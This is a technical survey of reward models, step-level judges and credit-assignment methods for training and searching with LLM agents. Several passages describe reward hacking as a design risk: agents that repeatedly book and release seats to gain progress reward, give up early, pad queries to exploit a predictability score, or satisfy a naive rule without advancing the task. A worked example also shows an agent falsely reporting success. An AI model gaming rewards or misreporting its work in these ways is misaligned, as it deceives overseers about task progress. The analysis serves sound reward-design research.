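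On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three runs per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The runs it chose solved 78.2% of the 500 tasks. Always choosing the Opus run would have solved 76.8%, or seven fewer tasks. A perfect judge would have solved 84.4%.

Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and then had Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supply the ratings. These ratings were right on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own. Kwok and colleagues have used the method as a training reward for mathematics and a robot task, but not for long coding runs.

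The score also tends to rise as a run goes on, with a rank correlation between step number and score of 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. Kwok and colleagues suggest using this trend to monitor progress, but because it appears in failed runs too, a rising score is only weak evidence that a run will succeed.

### Stronger policies

Policies have improved quickly since SWE-RM appeared. *XFlow* (June 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in a minimal agent program, solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified, more than the 74.6% that Max reached when SWE-RM chose among 32 runs. SWE-RM's result is no longer competitive, but its lessons about training data and context length may still apply.

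Runs by stronger policies also appear to be harder to judge. In every comparison Shum and colleagues published between the two Qwen3-Coder policies, AUC was lower on runs by Max than on runs by the weaker Flash. A strong policy's failed patches probably look more like correct ones. Some of its failures may also be correct patches that a faulty test rejects, and scoring those patches highly would lower a reward model's AUC.

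A reward model trained on last year's runs may do worse on runs from this year's policy. One remedy is to label a few hundred of the new policy's runs with tests, measure AUC within each task, and retrain the reward model if AUC has fallen. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026) avoids a separate reward model. The policy, acting as the judge, compares its own runs, and the resulting score adjusts the test reward within limits that keep every passing run above every failing one. The judge improves along with the policy, but it may overlook mistakes the policy makes.

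## Scoring single steps of an agent run

A score for a finished run helps a developer choose among several runs, but it comes too late to stop an agent from cancelling the wrong ticket. A process reward model scores each step, so it can compare possible actions before the agent takes one. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can't try booking a flight eight times and keep the best attempt, because the airline won't refund the other tickets.

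### What a step score can mean

A step score can measure whether the step was correct given what the agent knew, how much the step changed the chance of success, or whether it was the run's first mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight to Friday, and the agent starts with an 80% chance of success:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change (points) | First mistake? |
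|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the booking | Yes | 80% | 0 | |
| 2. Reserves a Saturday seat by mistake | No | 75% | −5 | Yes |
| 3. Releases it, searches Friday and finds one seat left | Yes | 60% | −15 | |
| 4. Cancels the old ticket before booking the seat, which then sells out | No | 5% | −55 | |
| 5. Reports that the flight has been moved | No | 0% | −5 | |

Correctness labels give steps 2, 4 and 5 the same score, although step 4 caused most of the harm. Scoring steps by the change in the chance of success gives step 4 the largest penalty, but it also penalises step 3, a sensible search that returned an unfavourable result. Step 1 gets no credit because the agent almost always looks up the booking, so the starting 80% chance of success already accounts for that step.

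The first mistake is step 2, which the agent corrected immediately. Some researchers instead look for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is step 4, because avoiding the Saturday reservation wouldn't have stopped the agent from cancelling too early.

The chance of success also depends on the policy that continues the run, so these labels become outdated as the policy improves, just like labels from simulated conversations.

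The natural way to choose the next action is to compare the chance of success after each candidate. Subtracting the chance of success before the step doesn't change the ranking, because all the candidates follow the same history. The subtraction matters only when a developer compares steps from different points in the run.

### Where the labels come from

**Human annotation.** People can judge whether a step was correct, but they need to read the whole run first. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had two experts label each of 8,509 steps, and they agreed on 89.1% of them (kappa 0.767). The experts could see labels from three language models. Other annotators relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so the models may have influenced the experts slightly.

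A developer can estimate the chance of success after a step from several continuations, as AgentRM's tree search does, but the estimates are noisy. With 16 continuations started before a step, 16 started after it, and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the change is about 18 percentage points. The 15-point drop at step 3 would be indistinguishable from noise.

An older rule labels a step as good if any continuation succeeds. With 16 continuations, a step that leaves a 5% chance of success has a 56% chance of getting the same label as one that leaves a 95% chance.

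**Inference from outcomes.** In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra continuations. They run the policy 16 times on each task, record how each run ends, and train a model to estimate the chance of success after every step. The target for a step is roughly a weighted average of the run's result and the model's current estimates for this step and later ones.

The weight of the actual result is 0.95 raised to the number of steps remaining, assuming no further discounting. The weight is 77% with five steps left and less than 1% with a hundred. On very long runs, the early labels would therefore depend almost entirely on the model's own estimates. The study didn't test runs that long, since its tasks allowed at most 6 or 20 rounds.

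### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues call the chance of success "promise" and its change since the previous step "progress". Their model learns both:

`loss = ½ × (error in promise)² + (error in progress)²`

They used the model to guide a beam search. The widest version keeps eight partial runs, tries eight next actions from each, and keeps the eight results with the highest scores. With a policy of 3 billion parameters, the results were:

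| Reward model guiding the search | WebShop (100 tasks) | BabyAI (90) | TextCraft (97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step model that gives every step the run's final result | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's lead is large on WebShop and the crafting game TextCraft, but negligible on the grid world BabyAI. Removing the progress term lowered performance, so the step-labelling method doesn't explain the whole lead.

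A wider search can also lower the success rate. On WebShop, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, guided by an outcome reward model, fell from 19.5% success to 8.0% when the search widened from two partial runs with two actions each to eight partial runs with eight actions each. An outcome reward model learns from finished runs, so it can misjudge unfinished ones, and a wider search gives it more of those to score.

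Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with labels from repeated continuations. Their labels needed about half as many sampled tokens on WebShop and led to 76.0% success, against 70.5% for the continuation labels. But the continuation labels followed the older any-success rule and came from a single run per task, so averaging over continuations, as in AgentRM, might work as well.

### Web-Shepherd: checklists for web tasks

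Web-Shepherd first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, then judges after each action whether each subgoal is done, in progress or not done:

`score = average over subgoals of [P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]`

For the flight, the checklist might be to find the booking, find a Friday seat, book it and cancel the old ticket. If these subgoals score 0.95, 0.75, 0.10 and 0, the overall score is 0.45. If the agent now cancels the old ticket, the last subgoal rises to 1 and the overall score to 0.70, although this action makes the run fail. Kim and colleagues made their checklists insensitive to the order of actions to allow different routes to the same goal. Where order matters, the checklist has to state it, for example "cancel the old ticket after booking the new seat".

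The reward model was trained on 40,000 step-level pairs, each containing a correct action that a person demonstrated on a real website and an alternative that a language model proposed. Rules filtered out alternatives that were probably valid too. On a benchmark built in a similar way, the reward model has to pick the demonstrated action out of five at each step. The 8-billion-parameter version chose correctly at every step in 85% of the WebArena runs, while GPT-4o did so in 15%. All the published percentages for these runs are multiples of 5, which suggests there were only about 20 runs, but a gap this wide is still convincing.

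With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, a tree search guided by Web-Shepherd solved 34.55% of the tasks in WebArena-lite. This was 10.9 points more than with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, at a tenth of the cost.

In both the training data and the benchmark, the correct action came from a person and the others came from language models. The reward model may have partly learned to recognise human browsing, which would help on this benchmark but less elsewhere.

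### PRInTS: how much a step helps a search for information

*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for agents that answer questions by searching the web. It labels each step with its information gain, the rescaled change the step makes in the success rate of repeated continuations. The model reads a running summary of the search and the latest tool result, reasons about a proposed step and predicts its gain. It also updates the summary.

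In training, the model receives one reward for predicting the gain accurately and another for scoring the better of two steps higher. The second reward has more weight when the two steps' gains are far apart, because small gaps may be noise.

In use, the agent proposes four next steps and takes the one that this 4-billion-parameter reward model scores highest. This raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 29.5% to 38.8%, and that of DeepResearch-30B, a specialised search agent, from 62.9% to 66.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.0 points on a smaller set of tests. A model trained on the same data to give only good/bad verdicts raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 1.5 points, which suggests that graded labels mattered a great deal.

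Accuracy also depended on the reward model's input. On three of the tests, it averaged 47.2% with the summary, 44.1% with the last two steps and 39.5% with the full history. These results don't show that full histories are always worse, because the model had been trained on summaries.

On one set of questions, two, four and eight candidates raised DeepResearch's accuracy by 2.5, 3.8 and 8.9 points, but accuracy fell with 16. Lee and colleagues found that the reward model increasingly chose promising-looking searches over candidates that already gave the correct answer, until the agent ran out of steps. The cause is errors in the predicted information gain, since no search can have a higher true gain than a step that gives the correct answer, which brings the chance of success to 100%. These errors do more harm with more candidates, as in best-of-N.

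### How accurately general models label steps

AgentProcessBench, which Fan and colleagues released in March 2026, tests whether a model can label every step of a run. It contains 1,000 runs by five agents on 200 tasks, which include questions about Wikipedia, web research, function calls and customer service. The labels are:

- **+1** for a correct step that advances the task
- **0** for a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid page that returns an error
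- **−1** for an incorrect or harmful step.

Steps that depend on an earlier error also get −1. If an agent misreads a booking number, every later step that uses the wrong number gets −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask. This rule makes labelling more consistent, but it means a −1 doesn't always mark a new mistake.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Each cell shows the percentage of steps labelled correctly, then the percentage of runs in which the model placed the first error correctly:

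| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 / 55.0 | 81.6 / 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 / 56.8 | 75.9 / 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 / 61.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 / 55.2 | 72.8 / 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 / 58.3 | 71.0 / 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B (2507) | 65.0 / 43.9 | 68.5 / 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 40.7 | 63.2 / 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | 58.9 / 44.4 | 60.0 / 44.4 |
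| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 44.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4 / 42.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 / 40.2 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3 / 37.5 | – |

According to the benchmark's statistics, about 63% of steps are correct, so a judge that labelled every step +1 would score about 63%. Eight of the 20 models scored lower. The first-error figures also include runs without errors, where a model is counted as right if it finds none.

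The models tended to label too many steps as correct, and they often labelled neutral steps +1. They also had trouble telling neutral exploration from errors. The value of an exploratory step may become clear only later, when the agent uses what it found or ignores it.

The share of correct steps is a poor measure of an agent. Qwen3-4B solved the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early on hard tasks. Suppose two agents each take two correct steps and then make the same mistake. If one stops there, 67% of its steps are correct. If the other takes seven more steps that depend on the mistake, 20% of its steps are correct, although both failed for the same reason. A policy trained to maximise this share could learn to give up. Comparing agents by where their first error occurs avoids this problem.

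Step labels can still help to choose among finished runs. On web research tasks with eight runs each, Fan and colleagues compared picking the first run that a judge considered successful with using step labels to choose among all such runs. Success (%) was:

| Judge | Final verdict only | Final verdict, then step labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 58.5 |
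| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 43.4 |

Taking the most common answer among the eight runs scored 49.1%, and a perfect judge would have scored 77.4%. The percentages imply only 53 tasks, so the 7.6-point gain for DeepSeek with reasoning amounts to four tasks. The final verdict was only pass or fail, and a graded score for the whole run might have separated the passing runs equally well.

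When the judges labelled each step without spreading errors, the result fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek with reasoning and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but rose slightly for DeepSeek without reasoning. Spreading errors seems to help only if the judge can reliably tell which steps depend on a mistake.

### Choosing between two tool calls

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced an easier test, *ToolPRMBench*, in January. Each of its 984 items gives a history and two possible next actions, one correct and one wrong, so guessing scores 50%. Some wrong actions come from a model that departs from a correct run at a single step. Others come from complete failed runs, in which a language model located the first error and proposed a correction.

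Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 75.1%, GPT-5 74.4% and Qwen3-14B 63.0%. Reward models for mathematics scored between 50.8% and 52.8%, and Web-Shepherd scored 49.2%, so skill at judging proofs or web pages didn't transfer to judging tool calls. A 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored highest, at 78.6%.

That lead comes entirely from one of the four parts of the benchmark, the items based on BFCL. The trained model, whose training data included similar items, scored 86.4% there, while GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Claude 45.9%. On the other three parts, the trained model averaged 76%, against about 85% for both GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 and Claude were also used in verifying the labels, so it is odd that they picked the action labelled wrong in more than half of the BFCL items. Some of these items may depend on tool conventions that are easy to miss, such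 as a copy command that works only within the current folder.

Li and colleagues then used the models to guide a best-of-8 search. Models that did well on the benchmark improved the agent more, and models with an accuracy below 50% often made it perform worse than it did without a search.

### Finding the first mistake in a long run

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested judges on much longer runs. Their benchmark, Traverse (September 2026), has 1,423 runs in which people marked the first mistake, if there was one. Failed runs average 28 steps in coding, 35 in terminal tasks and 12 in biology. Each cell shows how often a judge named the exact step, then how often it came within three steps (%):

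| Judge | Coding | Terminal | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 / 45.8 | 29.9 / 53.2 | 57.9 / 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 / 48.7 | 32.3 / 53.5 | 63.2 / 79.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1 / 32.4 | 22.7 / 39.9 | 52.6 / 84.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 / 31.5 | 27.7 / 46.8 | 36.8 / 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 / 30.7 | 32.2 / 54.2 | 50.0 / 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 / 17.3 | 24.6 / 41.9 | 39.5 / 76.3 |

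Errors were largest on the longest runs within each field, too. Newer models may do better, but none of these judges could reliably identify the step a developer should fix.

Rahman and colleagues consider it much easier to detect that a run contains a mistake, but their figures give only weak support for this. The best judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.9% on coding runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. Flagging every run would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, because so many of the runs contain a mistake. The best judge clearly beat this rule only on the biology runs, with 80.0% against 54%.

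A first mistake doesn't always decide the result. Coding agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs with a first mistake, often because a failing test exposed the error. Terminal agents recovered in only 19% of such runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single first mistake, because several weak decisions added up. A reward based only on the first mistake would therefore penalize many coding runs that succeed and miss many failures.

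Rahman and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge, Scout, on human step labels. Most steps are correct, so a judge that labels everything correct can look good. Their reward prevents this by multiplying two rates:

`step reward = share of correct steps recognised × share of mistakes recognised`

A judge that calls every step correct scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two rates would give it 0.5. A smaller part of the reward depends on the verdict for the whole run, so the judge can learn something before it finds its first mistake.

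Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general models, including in biology, which its training data didn't cover. It also chose well among finished runs, scoring 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge and 81.8% for a single attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 78.0%, only three tasks ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. Its training runs came from earlier collections on the same two families of tasks, so the gain from 50.1% to 53.2% in biology is better evidence of general skill. In these tests, Scout ranked runs by the probability that the whole run was correct. The results therefore show that training on step labels can produce a good outcome score, but they don't measure how well Scout's step labels would guide a search.

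### Tracing an error through the steps that use it

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, look for the decisive error and, like the other methods they tested, know that the run has failed. Published in October, DeFA uses a general language model in several stages:

1. Record which steps use the instructions or results of earlier steps.
2. List the steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
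3. Trace where each suspected error came from, and whether later steps repeated or corrected it.
4. Choose the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. Following the links from step 19 back to step 12 showed that the ranking was complete, so the decisive error was at step 16.

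On 184 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, DeFA identified the exact faulty step in 52.7% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the best earlier method using the same model. Removing the links between steps from the final stage's input lowered this to 40.2%, even though the input still included the same suspected steps. On a newer benchmark with planted errors, DeFA reached 80.3%.

Long runs remain a serious problem. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA's exact accuracy was only 17.2%, and the earlier methods did worse.

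A developer who needs only the approximate location of the decisive step may not need DeFA. Using a single prompt to ask for the step identified it exactly in only 17.9% of the runs, but came within three steps in 68.5%, compared with 71.7% for Deng and colleagues' method. But many of these runs are short, so coming within three steps is often easy.

### When step scores are good enough to guide a search

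Choosing between two candidate actions requires much less than finding a mistake among a hundred steps. Suppose each action that a policy samples is right 90% of the time, and a task takes 20 steps that must all be right. Without a search, the agent succeeds 12% of the time. Now let a judge choose between two sampled actions at each step. Its choice matters only in the 18% of cases where one action is right and the other wrong:

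| Judge's accuracy on those cases | Right action at each step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94.5% | 32% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 12% |
| 40% | 88.2% | 8% |

Even a moderately accurate judge can therefore help a lot, while one that is less than 50% accurate does harm. This matches what Li and colleagues found. Real runs are less strict because agents can recover from some mistakes.

Developers have to measure the judge's accuracy on their own tools. Web-Shepherd did well on web tasks, but it scored at chance on ToolPRMBench and improved Qwen3-32B's average by only 0.5 points in the tests by Lee and colleagues. For a first check, a few hundred pairs of actions that the policy proposes are enough, provided both actions in a pair follow the same history. If the judge gets 65% of 300 such pairs right, the margin of error is about 5 points, so it is very probably better than chance.

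If the judge passes this check, four candidates per step is a sensible start for the search. The developer can then increase the number as long as the success rate on complete tasks keeps rising. The search should also have a stopping rule, such as having the agent submit its answer once a separate check accepts it, so that a preference for exploring can't use up all the steps.

If the developer can't reset the environment, as on a live booking site, the judge can only compare proposed actions before the agent carries one out. Because a wrong cancellation or payment can't be reversed, a program should also check that the conditions for it are met, for example that the new seat is booked before the agent cancels the old one.

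On long runs, a judge's guess at the first mistake is too imprecise for choosing a single step to penalize or rewrite, but it can help a developer choose where to resume a failed coding run. The best judges came within three steps of the first mistake in almost half of these runs, so a developer could restart several steps before the suspected mistake and use the tests to check whether the new attempt is better.

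## Dividing credit between intermediate and final actions in training

An error in a step score affects one run when the score guides a search, but in training the policy learns from the score, so a repeated error has a lasting effect on how the policy acts. The simplest way to avoid such errors is to reward only the final result.

### One advantage for the whole run

Developers usually train agents on outcomes with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the results:

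`advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group`

Suppose four runs of the flight task earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every step is assigned the advantage of its run. If a successful agent reserved a Saturday seat by mistake and released it before booking Friday, training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct booking. If a failed agent began by looking up the right booking, training discourages that step.

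These errors tend to cancel out over many runs, because a harmful step occurs more often in failures than in successes. But this takes a lot of data. Suppose half of all runs succeed, but only 40% of those with the mistaken reservation do. The step's average advantage is then about −0.2. The advantage in a single run varies by about 1 in either direction, so distinguishing −0.2 from zero takes roughly 100 runs containing the mistake.

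A group in which every run fails still gives the policy no training signal, and such groups are common early in training. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), all eight runs of a small policy failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld's household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on the online shop WebShop. Adding a learned score for the whole run, as with SWE-RM, breaks the tie between failed runs but still gives every step in a run the same advantage.

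*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. It finds that a single outcome reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers mostly respond by creating rewards for individual steps.

### Paying for changes in progress

One way to reward a step is by how much it increases progress on the task. Suppose progress on the flight task is 0 at the start, 0.2 after the agent finds the booking, still 0.2 after it runs a search that returns nothing, 0.6 after it books a Friday seat and 1.0 after it cancels the old ticket. The rewards for the four steps are then 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.4.

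If a developer rewards progress but doesn't penalize setbacks, to avoid discouraging exploration, the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. For example, an agent that gets 0.4 for booking a seat could release it without penalty and book it again for another 0.4. Three bookings would give it more reward than completing the task. If releasing the seat subtracts 0.4, each extra round adds nothing to the total.

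Rewarding the agent after every step for its current level of progress creates a similar problem, because the agent collects more reward by staying in a good state for longer. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TEV*. Runs became longer, and more of them used up the context window before the agent submitted its work.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus for changes in progress can leave the best policy unchanged. Their method is called potential-based shaping, and the progress measure Φ is the potential:

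`bonus = γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before it)`

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and it must be the same discount that training applies to the task's own rewards. If training uses γ = 0.95 but the bonus is a plain difference without γ, booking the seat adds 0.4 and releasing it one step later subtracts only 0.38, so the agent can gain reward by repeating the two actions.

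Φ must also depend only on the state. If it depends on what happened earlier in the run, the state has to include that history.

Finally, Φ must be zero once the run is over. In the successful run, the last step earns the task reward of 1 minus the 0.6 of progress already credited, which again gives 0.4. An agent that gives up at 0.6 loses that 0.6 when it stops, so its total is zero. Every failed run therefore has the same total, however far it got, and GRPO again has no differences in reward to learn from when every run in a group fails. To learn from such groups, a developer has to let failed runs keep some credit, which means giving up the guarantee.

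### TRACE: how predictable the answer has become

Most tasks come without a progress measure. For questions with a short known answer, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, construct one from how predictable the answer is. A frozen copy of the original policy reads the record after each tool call, and the developer calculates the log-probability that it gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The policy being trained doesn't see this answer. The credit for a turn, meaning a tool call and its result, is:

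`gap = −(average log-probability of the correct answer) + a small constant`

`credit = log(gap before the turn / gap after the turn)`

A turn that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, wherever it occurs. Tao and colleagues use the ratio because equal changes in log-probability can reflect very different amounts of progress. One tool call raised the typical probability of each answer token from 0.6% to 21%, and another raised it from 0.002% to 0.08%. The log-probability rose by about 3.55 both times, but only the first call made the answer tokens reasonably probable. The formula gives the first call 1.18 and the second 0.41.

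The credits in a run add up to the log of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so repeated searches that find nothing new add nothing to the total.

A search often helps only once the agent opens one of the results. Tao and colleagues therefore average each turn's credit with those of the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In one example, the agent had to find where a Nepali boxer had lost a match. Its first search received a credit of 0.88, and opening a match report that included the venue received 5.86. Averaging changed these to 2.28 and 3.26. The averaged credits no longer add up exactly to the overall change.

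The last few turns also receive a share of the run's outcome advantage. Training then uses:

`advantage = GRPO advantage of the run + 0.2 × turn credit`

The table shows average accuracy (%) on four tests of web research:

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

TRACE beat GRPO on all four tests with both policies, but outcome rewards alone achieved about three quarters of the improvement. On one test, the 4B policy scored 30.0% with GRPO, 32.4% when plain changes in log-probability were used as credit, and 35.5% when the ratio was used. Looking too far ahead lowered accuracy to 28.9%, probably because turns then received credit for later events they had little to do with. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance.

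The credit can penalise a sensible step that turns out badly. In one successful run, the agent received about −1 for each of two plausible pages it opened that didn't contain the answer, then 6.05 for a third page. The policy may also learn to exploit the measure by listing many candidate answers in a query. The frozen model reads the agent's queries as well as the results, so such a list could make the correct answer more predictable. The outcome reward limits the benefit of doing so but doesn't remove it.

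Tao and colleagues tested TRACE only on questions with short answers. They doubt it would work for a patch that spans several files, since a correct patch can differ greatly from the reference.

### Partial credit for runs that fail

A developer who has a worked solution can give credit for each intermediate result that a run reaches. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows why simply counting these results is biased. Suppose the worked solution has five results, the last of which is the answer. One run reaches the first four but not the answer, and scores 4. Another takes a shorter route that skips three results but reaches the answer, and scores 2, so training would favour the failed run.

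Progressive point matching corrects this by counting a point as reached once the run has reached everything that depends on it. All points lead to the answer, so any run that reaches the answer scores 5. The reward for each segment of a run is the increase in score over that segment.

Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are then the same as under outcome rewards if some policy can reach the answer with certainty. Their proof is that a policy must reach the answer to get the maximum score, so its average score can equal the maximum only if it always succeeds.

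The condition matters when a task is too hard or the token limit is too tight. Suppose only two policies are available. The first succeeds half the time and otherwise reaches no points, while the second always reaches four points but never the answer. Their average scores are 2.5 and 4, so the reward favours the policy that never succeeds.

The benefit of partial credit grows with task length, because complete successes become exponentially rarer. A policy that gets each subtask right 90% of the time completes only about one in 38,000 runs with 100 subtasks. For n subtasks, each with a chance p of success, Fu and colleagues calculate how the ratio of signal to noise in the training update changes with n:

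| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio grows or shrinks like |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | p^(n/2) |
| Partial credit, shared by the whole run | 1 / √n |
| Partial credit, given to each turn | 1 / log n or better |

The last two rows need additional regularity conditions. When the subtasks are independent, the ratio for turn-level credit even increases, like √n.

They tested this on generated mathematics problems of adjustable length. A Gemini model judged which reference points each quarter of a solution had reached. Success rates (%) for Qwen3-1.7B were:

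| Training reward | Short problems | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Partial credit, whole run | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Partial credit, each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Giving credit for each segment doubled the success rate on long problems but did slightly worse than outcome rewards alone on short ones. Results were mixed on real mathematics problems, where segment credit had higher accuracy than outcome rewards on held-out problems (45.9% compared with 44.1%) but lower accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition (53.5% compared with 56.0%). Fu and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on agents with long tool-use runs.

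Hu and colleagues did train agents on partial progress. They generate each task from a complete hidden description of the correct result. In one task, for example, they create a correct retail database, export it to files, corrupt the files in known ways and ask the agent to rebuild the database. A program can then compare the agent's files with the correct intermediate results after every turn. A result earns credit only to the extent that the results it depends on are correct. The reward for the whole run is:

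`reward = 1 if the run passes + 0.25 × final progress`

A run must submit its work to pass. A passing run earns 1.25, and a failed run earns at most 0.25. Each turn's advantage is its remaining reward minus the group's average remaining reward at the same turn. Subtracting the whole-run average instead would penalise late turns, which have less progress reward left to earn.

On the database task, all 192 runs by a trained and an untrained policy failed under the outcome reward. But final progress varied among the runs in each of the 24 groups, so every group could contribute to training.

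Although no failed run can score higher than a pass, the reward can favour a worse policy. Suppose policy A passes 10% of its runs and its failures end at 0.9 progress, while policy B passes 25% and its failures end at zero. With a progress weight of 0.25, A's average reward is 0.33 and B's is 0.31. At this weight, the worse policy can earn the higher average only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Lowering the weight reduces the risk, but it has no effect in groups where every run fails because the weight cancels out there, as it does with Agent-RRM's score.

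Hu and colleagues compared outcome rewards with progress rewards by training a policy with 9 billion parameters and testing it on 18 long tasks. The average score was 0.25 with outcome rewards, the same as before training, and 0.29 with progress rewards. The number of tasks solved at least once in five attempts rose from one to two. This is weak evidence about final performance, but a training step took 46% less compute with progress rewards, because training with outcome rewards meant discarding many groups in which every run got the same result.

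### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds states that occurred in several runs of the same task, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares what followed each action taken there. It doesn't need a progress measure or a reference solution.

Suppose two agents see the same search results. One clicks a product and completes a correct purchase two steps later. With a discount of 0.95 per step, its click gets a return of 0.90. The other clicks a different product and fails, so its click gets 0. GiGPO normalises these returns as in GRPO, which gives the clicks advantages of +1 and −1, and adds each to the advantage of its whole run. If both agents succeed but the second finishes ten steps after its click, its return is 0.60, so the click on the quicker route gets the higher advantage.

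Both actions start from the same state, so comparing them doesn't require estimating how good that state was. But a single later result is a noisy measure of an action, and if all runs fail, the returns are all zero.

In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, GiGPO succeeded on 86.3% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 66.3% for GRPO, and on 66.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 59.1%. On the web research tests used for TRACE, GiGPO did worse than GRPO, averaging 26.5% against 29.5% with the 4B policy and 29.7% against 32.5% with the 30B policy. The difference is probably because agents often return to the same state in a household simulator, which has few rooms and objects, while two research runs rarely produce identical records.

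### Asking a general model about each step

Fan and colleagues get step credit from Jev, the general decision model already mentioned as a judge of long documents. They don't train it for the task. Jev reads the log of a finished run and returns, for every step, the probability that it made progress. The log also states whether the run succeeded. The credit is:

`credit = (step's probability − average over all steps in the group) / standard deviation`

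They set a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation, so that tiny differences don't become large credits. The credit is then added to the advantage from GRPO or GiGPO. Success rates (%) for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters were:

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with step credit | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
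| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with step credit | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |

The credit is also useful when every run in a group fails. In nine such groups, steps that reached a new place, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the tenth with the most credit. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld training run and took under 2% of the training time.

The same formula failed on WebShop at first. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Training therefore discouraged all buying, and within three updates purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 runs. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. The credit then favours good purchases over bad ones without favouring searches over purchases.

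A developer can detect this problem before training by averaging the scores for each kind of action. If the actions that complete the task score below the overall average, the developer should assign credit by comparing each action with others of the same kind.

To test whether a simpler signal would be enough, Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a rule that gave 1 to any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The policy learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but didn't advance the task. After 60 updates, it succeeded on 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with Jev's credit.

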